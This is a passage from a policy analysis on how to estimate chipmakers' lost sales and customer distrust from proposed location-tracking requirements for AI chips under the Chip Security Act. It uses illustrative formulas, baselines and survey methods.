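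This is only a hypothesis, and the dates count against its strongest version. China's regulator linked tracking with remote shutdown on 31 July 2025, before Nvidia published its post. Foster had proposed both location checks and a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, so supporters of tracking also encouraged people to link the two. Nvidia may even have reassured some customers by firmly denying in its post that its chips contained a kill switch.

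Chinese state media continued to link the features after the post. In mid-August, CGTN grouped location tracking with "license locking" and usage monitoring, and suggested that American chips might already include them. That is consistent with the hypothesis, but CGTN could have taken the idea from the regulator. It also had newer material, since two days later it cited reports that trackers had already been found in some American exports. Those reports would worry a customer more than anything a trade association wrote.

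Researchers could test the hypothesis by surveying data-centre buyers. They would give all the buyers the same description of a location check, add the comparison with a kill switch for a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone what discount they would want. If both halves asked for the same discount, the comparison probably did little harm.

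## How a feasibility study should price lost sales and distrust

Nvidia's objections are weak evidence of how much a location check would cost it. An analyst doing a feasibility study can instead split the loss into parts, such as how many customers would leave and whether others would buy the chips those customers would have bought, and look for separate evidence on each. The total will still be uncertain, but readers can see which assumptions produce it and replace the ones they doubt.

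### From refused chips to lost profit

For one market in one year, the chipmaker's lost profit is:

Lost profit = R × q × (1 − d) × g + R × (1 − q) × δ

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Revenue the maker would earn without the feature | $10 billion |
| q | Share of that revenue lost because customers or governments refuse the feature | 5% |
| d | Resale share: the part of the refused chips that the maker can sell to someone else at the same price | 0% or 80% |
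| g | Profit margin on a sale, after the cost of making the chip | 70% |
| δ | Average discount on the chips that the original customers still buy | 0% |

The first half of the formula covers chips that customers refuse, and the second half covers discounts. A discounted chip costs just as much to make, so the whole discount comes out of profit and is not multiplied by the margin.

With the values in the table, customers refuse $500 million of chips. If nobody else buys them, the maker loses 70% of that, or $350 million. If it can resell 80% of them, $100 million of chips stay unsold and the loss falls to $70 million. These figures are invented, not estimates for Nvidia.

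The most expensive server network in the published engineering estimates costs $12.5 million a year. The loss in the example is 28 times that amount without resale and almost six times with resale. Without resale, the loss equals the server cost when q is only 0.18%. That is about $18 million of sales, or 600 chips at $30,000 each, which a single neocloud might order.

Discounts can cost the maker more than refusals. If the customers who stay get 1% off, the maker loses another $95 million, more than the $70 million it loses on refused chips when it can resell most of them.

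The analyst then subtracts the profit on any sales that the feature makes possible, for instance because Washington grants more licences for chips that report their location. The same allowance for resale applies here, because during a shortage somebody else would have bought the chip that goes to a newly licensed buyer in Malaysia. Suppose the new licences bring in $300 million of orders, with a profit of $210 million. If 80% of those chips would have found another buyer anyway, the gain is only $42 million. Allowing for resale in the losses but not in the gains would make a net loss of $28 million look like a profit of $140 million.

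### Choosing the baseline

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the White House, explains how agencies should estimate costs in a guide called Circular A-4. The Trump administration brought back the 2003 version in 2025. OMB asks agencies to compare a rule with a baseline, which is their best assessment of how the world would look without the rule, and to try more than one baseline if several are reasonable and the choice changes the result.

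For China, the baseline matters more than any other number. The table assumes that a location check would reduce Chinese purchases by 30%, that the maker could not sell those chips to other buyers, and that its margin is 70%. The sales figures are again invented.

| Baseline | Yearly sales without the feature | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| Free sale | $20 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Licensed sale of a few chips | $1 billion | $210 million |
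| Ban | $0 | $0 |

The realistic baseline for Blackwell sales to China is a ban, because the US government already refuses to license them and Congress may write that refusal into law for at least 18 months. An analyst who assumed unrestricted sales instead would count losses already caused by export controls as a cost of the location check.

The cost under a ban is near zero but may not be exactly zero. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in one recent quarter from less advanced chips in China, as Faisal reported in December. The Chip Security Act covers only data-centre chips, so it would probably not affect most of those sales directly, but Beijing could still retaliate against them. The ban may also end. If Congress passed both measures in December 2026, the tracking rule would be due a year later and the ban could lapse in mid-2028. An analyst who sees a 25% chance that sales would then resume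 at $8 billion a year should use an expected R of $2 billion from that date.

Outside China, the baseline has to include the November 2026 remote access rule. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Faisal's November article. If a study wrongly attributed even 1% of that to location checks, it would overstate the sales lost to those checks by $440 million to $620 million, about as much as all the refused chips account for in the worked example.

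Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds is harder to assign to either the baseline or the proposal. If Nvidia would keep the requirement without any law, the tool belongs in the baseline, and the Act would cause little extra distrust among those neoclouds. If Nvidia adopted it mainly to prevent the law and would drop it once the law became unlikely, some of the distrust is a cost of the proposal. A study could report results under both assumptions.

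The right baseline also depends on the study's purpose. A historian measuring what tracking proposals cost Nvidia should compare events with a world in which nobody introduced the bill. The Commerce Department has to decide what to require from now on, so its estimate should leave out H20 orders that disappeared in 2025, because no decision it makes in 2027 will bring them back.

### Splitting the market

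A worldwide average q would hide differences that should affect the design of the rule. The example below divides the same $10 billion of sales among three invented groups of customers, with an 80% resale share and a 70% margin for each group.

| Customers | Sales | q | Lost profit | Profit from new licences | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European companies | $5 billion | 2% | $14 million | $0 | −$14 million |
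| European governments | $1 billion | 20% | $28 million | $0 | −$28 million |
| Southeast Asian neoclouds | $4 billion | 5% | $28 million | $42 million | +$14 million |
| Total | $10 billion | 5% | $70 million | $42 million | −$28 million |

The government customers buy a tenth of the chips but account for two-fifths of the lost profit. If the Commerce Department let them use inspections instead of location checks, and they did not mind inspections, the total net loss would disappear. Huizenga's June 2026 text would allow this because it would let the Secretary vary the mechanism by region and customer.

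The study should group buyers by their reasons for refusing the chip. Location alone is a poor guide, because a defence ministry and a web-hosting company in the same city may have little in common as buyers. Four distinctions probably matter most: whether the government can exclude the chip, whether the sale needs a US licence, whether the buyer runs sensitive systems, and whether it could realistically use another company's chips.

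A feasibility study should treat market-access costs differently from trust costs. When a thousand companies decide separately whether to buy, the share of sales lost will be roughly steady, but a government that excludes a product may remove almost the whole market at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country with $2 billion of yearly purchases bans tracked chips. The expected loss is $200 million, but actual sales will fall by either nothing or about $2 billion, which a company needs to know when it plans production.

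### Resale while chips are scarce

In November 2026 demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeded supply. According to Faisal's summary of a report in The Information, Nvidia was asking neoclouds for lists of their customers before allocating chips, and could take chips back if a data centre fell behind schedule. A company that can reassign chips loses little when one buyer drops out. For Nvidia's standard products, the resale share might be 90% or more during such a shortage.

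That can change quickly. In the same month, after the remote access rule came out, thousands of Nvidia B300s bought for data centres with Chinese tenants appeared on the resale market. The price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month, to $7.19 an hour. These resales and rentals are not Nvidia's own sales, but they compete with its new chips. A neocloud that can get a spare B300 this week may cancel an order for delivery next spring.

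If Nvidia resold a refused chip at a 7% discount, it would lose 7% of the price instead of its 70% margin, so the chip would count as nine-tenths resold. The bigger risk is that other customers hear about the discount and ask for it too. A 1% price cut across a $10 billion market costs $100 million, even if it helps the maker resell every refused chip.

A study should therefore estimate the resale share for each year in which the rule would apply. The final rule would come about a year after enactment, so the shortage of late 2026 may be over before the first mandatory check. Chipmakers are adding capacity, and demand for computing power could grow more slowly than they expect. In the worked example, resale shares of 90% in the first year, 60% in the second and 20% in the third would produce losses of $35 million, $140 million and $280 million. Applying the first year's share to all three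 years would understate the total loss by more than three-quarters.

The resale share also differs by product. For a chip designed for one country, such as the H20, it is close to zero even in a boom. The margin also understates the loss if the chips already exist, because the maker has already spent the production cost and loses nearly the whole price.

Counting a chip as resold leaves out the loss of the original customer's future orders. If a neocloud switches to AMD, Nvidia may not lose sales overall until supply catches up with demand. The formula can account for this delayed loss if the analyst raises q in later years, but not if they assume that a resold chip means no loss.

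### Estimating the drop in purchases

The hardest input is q, the share of purchases lost because of the feature. Researchers could estimate it in at least six ways.

A buyer survey works best if it makes people choose between priced options. Researchers might offer a data-centre manager an Nvidia chip with a location check for $28,500, the same chip without one for $30,000, and an AMD chip for $27,000, then change the prices and ask again. With enough answers, they can estimate how many buyers would leave and what discount would keep the others. But buyers aren't bound by their answers. A manager who wants a discount has an incentive to threaten to leave, and after the Snowden leaks far more customers said they distrusted American providers than stopped using them. OMB prefers evidence from real decisions for this reason. The researchers also have to weight the answers by spending. If 10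 of 100 buyers refuse the chip but make only 1% of purchases, q is 1%.

When the bill advanced, any effect on Nvidia's share price would have been too small to show how much profit investors expected the company to lose. If investors expected to lose $350 million of profit a year and valued that loss at ten times the yearly amount, Nvidia would be worth $3.5 billion less. That is 0.07% of a $5 trillion company, whereas an ordinary daily move of 2% is $100 billion. Different pieces of news also tend to arrive at the same time. On 3 December, Senator Scott approved three chip bills for the defence package shortly before Huang testified on live television, and no statistical method can reliably divide one day's share movement among those events.

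Neoclouds are smaller, so a loss would show up more clearly in their share prices. Nebius fell 26.7% and CoreWeave 19.9% between 13 November and the end of the month, according to Faisal, but the remote access rule is the obvious reason. It would be more useful to compare the two companies in the days after the announcement on 30 November, because Nvidia's tracking requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, which should include Amsterdam-based Nebius but not CoreWeave, which is American. If Nebius fell noticeably more than CoreWeave, investors may have expected tracking to hurt its business. Two companies are far too few to prove this, and the result would measure Nebius's loss rather than Nvidia's.

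Procurement records show what buyers required. But private companies, which buy most AI chips, don't publish tenders, and even a public notice rarely explains why a bidder lost. Nvidia's new customer lists could fill part of this gap, because they should show which tenants a neocloud expected to serve and how much capacity each one wanted. If a bank disappeared from the list after the neocloud installed the monitoring software, researchers could ask the bank why.

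A staged rollout is probably the best way to estimate q for neoclouds. Nvidia could introduce the Fleet Intelligence requirement in some countries a few months before others. If orders fall by 7% where the requirement applies and by 2% where it does not yet, the estimate of q is 5%, since the 2% fall presumably has other causes.

The comparison will overstate lost sales if Nvidia measures deliveries instead of orders. During a shortage, chips refused in the first group of countries go to the second, so deliveries fall in one and rise in the other. Buyers may also order early to avoid the requirement. The rollout may overstate a law's effect on Nvidia's sales, because switching to AMD would not get around a law, or understate it if customers resent a government mandate more than Nvidia's own requirement.

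Expert forecasts are quick and can cover events that have never happened, such as a European ban on tracked chips. The researchers should ask for probabilities, for example that q will exceed 1%, 5% or 20% in a given market by 2029, and test the forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve within months. Outside forecasters have less reason to exaggerate than chipmakers but also know less.

Past cases are the cheapest source and the least precise. They can suggest which buyers are likely to leave, but not how many.

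The best method depends on the market. For European companies, a priced survey checked against later orders would be reasonable. For neoclouds, results from the rollout should carry more weight. For China, q depends mostly on a few officials, so forecasts of their decisions are likely to be more useful than a survey of engineers.

### Reporting a range

In the worked example, the lost profit with resale was $70 million. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others at q = 5%, a resale share of 80% and no discount.

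| Input | Low-cost value | Lost profit | High-cost value | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases lost (q) | 1% | $14 million | 10% | $140 million |
| Resale share (d) | 90% | $35 million | 20% | $280 million |
| Discount (δ) | 0% | $70 million | 1% | $165 million |

With these ranges, the resale share affects the result most. Researchers with a limited budget might learn more from spending a month checking Nvidia's order book to see who was waiting for chips than from running another survey about trust. Other ranges could give a different answer, so this exercise is worth doing before collecting the data.

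If all three inputs take their low-cost values, the loss is $7 million, which is less than the server bill. If all take their high-cost values, it is $650 million. Neither outcome is likely. The inputs are also correlated. When chips are plentiful, buyers can demand discounts and refused chips are hard to resell, so a high resale share should usually go with a small discount. The simplest solution is to build two complete scenarios, one with scarce chips and one with plentiful chips, and give a range for each. A more thorough study could randomly draw thousands of sets of correlated values and report the spread of results. OMB expects a formal analysis of uncertainty for rules with economic effects of $1 billion a year or more, and a tracking mandate could reach that threshold if a large market closed.

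### Nvidia's loss and the country's loss

Nvidia can lose money without the United States losing the same amount. If a neocloud rejects Nvidia's monitoring tool and buys from AMD, another American company, AMD gains some of the profit Nvidia loses. If Nvidia gives a 1% discount to an American cloud company for chips in Malaysia, the money moves from one American company to another. OMB treats such payments as transfers, which agencies should report separately from costs. The same discount to a Malaysian company is a loss to the United States and a gain to Malaysia.

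The national loss can also be larger than the company's. If China refused $100 million of H200s on which Nvidia would have made a 70% margin before paying a 25% tariff, Nvidia would lose $45 million and the US Treasury $25 million, for a national loss of $70 million. Lost sales might also help Huawei improve its chips, or leave Nvidia with less money for research. Those effects may be important, but they are hard to price, and a study should not add them to the total without explanation.

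OMB asks agencies to concentrate on effects on people in the United States and to report effects on other countries separately. If a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur closes because tenants dislike tracking, the owner's loss does not belong in the domestic total, though American diplomats may care about it.

Several kinds of double counting are easy to miss:

- If a government excludes a fifth of the market and 5% of the remaining customers refuse the chips, q is 24%, not 25%, because nobody can refuse a chip they were already forbidden to buy.
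- A fall in Nvidia's share price is the market's estimate of its future lost profit. Adding it to the lost profit counts the same money twice.
- When Dell loses the sale of a server, its lost revenue includes the price of the Nvidia chips inside. An estimate for the whole industry should add up each company's profit, not its revenue.
- A write-off of unsold chips, such as Nvidia's H20 charge, overlaps with lost sales.

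The study should count reduced smuggling as a benefit of the rule rather than subtract it from the maker's lost profit, even if nobody can put a dollar value on it.

### The cost analysis in the June 2026 House text

Huizenga's amendment would require the Commerce Secretary to analyse "the potential costs associated with implementing such chip security mechanisms", but it does not mention lost sales. An official could reasonably read "implementing" to cover only software, servers and inspections, and the analysis would then omit lost sales, as the existing estimates do.

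A second, more specific assessment would be due within two years and then every year for three more. It would cover possible improvements to the mechanisms, and its cost analysis would have to include their effect on the chips' performance and the risk of new vulnerabilities. The required costs don't include foreign customers' reactions either. The listed benefits do include better management of companies' global inventories, so the drafters had commercial effects in mind.

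Other parts of the text give the Secretary good reason to look at lost sales anyway. The mechanisms that the first report recommends must be cost-effective and must ensure American technology leadership, which is hard to judge without asking whether foreign customers would buy elsewhere. The Secretary would also have to assess foreign competitors each year. Both reports would include any recommendations for looser export rules for chips with the mechanisms, and those looser rules would produce the gains in the formula. The government might not follow the recommendations, so if the Secretary thinks there is a 40% chance that it will, the analysis should count 40% of the expected gain.

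The first report would be due in late July 2027 if the president signed the bill at the end of December. That is enough time for a priced survey and a careful look at chipmakers' orders, but probably not for a full rollout test, whose results could go into the second assessment. The proposed rule would follow only 60 days after the first report, so officials would have little time to change the design if the cost figures surprised them.

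The text would bring the programme under the confidentiality provisions of the main export-control law, which should make companies more willing to share prices and customer names. It requires consultation with companies in the supply chain and independent experts, but does not specifically mention foreign buyers, whose decisions determine q. It would also extend to the programme that law's exemption from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies often challenge federal rules in court. A chipmaker would therefore have trouble getting a judge to reject the rule because of a poor cost analysis.

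The amendment does not seem to have entered the House's defence bill in July. The House Rules Committee limited floor debate to amendments printed in its report. It allowed more than 300 and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. No chip security amendment appears in the House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments, *H.R. 8800*, where Huizenga's only entry concerns transfers of missile technology to Australia and Britain. The list skips number 43, so it is not conclusive. The House then passed the bill, as Speaker Johnson's office announced on 22 July in *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

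The Chip Security Act had another route through the Senate. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Banks's office, reported in mid-July that the Act would be in the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by the senators in charge of the defense bill. Leaders of both chambers have since agreed to include the Act in the final package, but their agreement does not establish which version they chose. Faisal's summary of 4 December describes a duty to require location tracking or inventory monitoring and does not mention a cost analysis. Until Congress publishes the text, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure that the analysis will be required, though the Commerce Department could do one even if it isn't.

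### What a study should disclose

A reader should be able to repeat the calculation with different assumptions. For that, the study needs to publish:

- the baseline, with its date and the other laws and company policies it includes;
- sales by market and year, based on where the chips go and not where customers pay for them;
- the estimate of q for each market, the method behind it and who paid for the research;
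- the resale share, margin and discount, with a low and a high value for each;
- every gain, with the change in export rules that it depends on;
- the maker's loss and the national loss as separate totals.

Some of the sales figures will be confidential. The Commerce Department could publish totals for groups of countries and give Congress the details in a restricted annex, though Huizenga's text allows such an annex only for classified material. The department should at least let an independent economist check the confidential version.

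### When a guess is worse than a blank

One might object that a guessed number is worse than none, because people remember a figure and forget the warnings attached to it. This happened with Forrester's $180 billion estimate after the Snowden leaks. If the Commerce Department published a figure of $350 million, lobbyists would soon quote it, and few would mention the resale share.

Officials who leave out an estimate of lost sales still have to choose a rule. If they count only the costs of servers and salaries, they will in practice treat lost sales as zero. That is also a guess, and for most markets probably a worse one than the estimate they left out.

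An analyst can avoid much of the problem by reporting a break-even figure instead of claiming that customers will refuse 5% of the chips. Without resale, the loss would exceed the cost of the servers if customers refused more than 0.18% of the chips, or about one in 560. With an 80% resale share, the threshold is 0.9%. Officials can then ask neoclouds and cloud companies whether a loss of that size is plausible, which is much easier to answer than how large the loss will be. OMB recommends this kind of threshold analysis when an agency cannot put a number on an important effect.

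The objection is strongest for retaliation by the Chinese government. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about its probability by a factor of ten, and an average of their answers would look more precise than it is. A study would do better to describe two or three retaliation scenarios, give the loss in each, and note beside the total that it excludes these losses.
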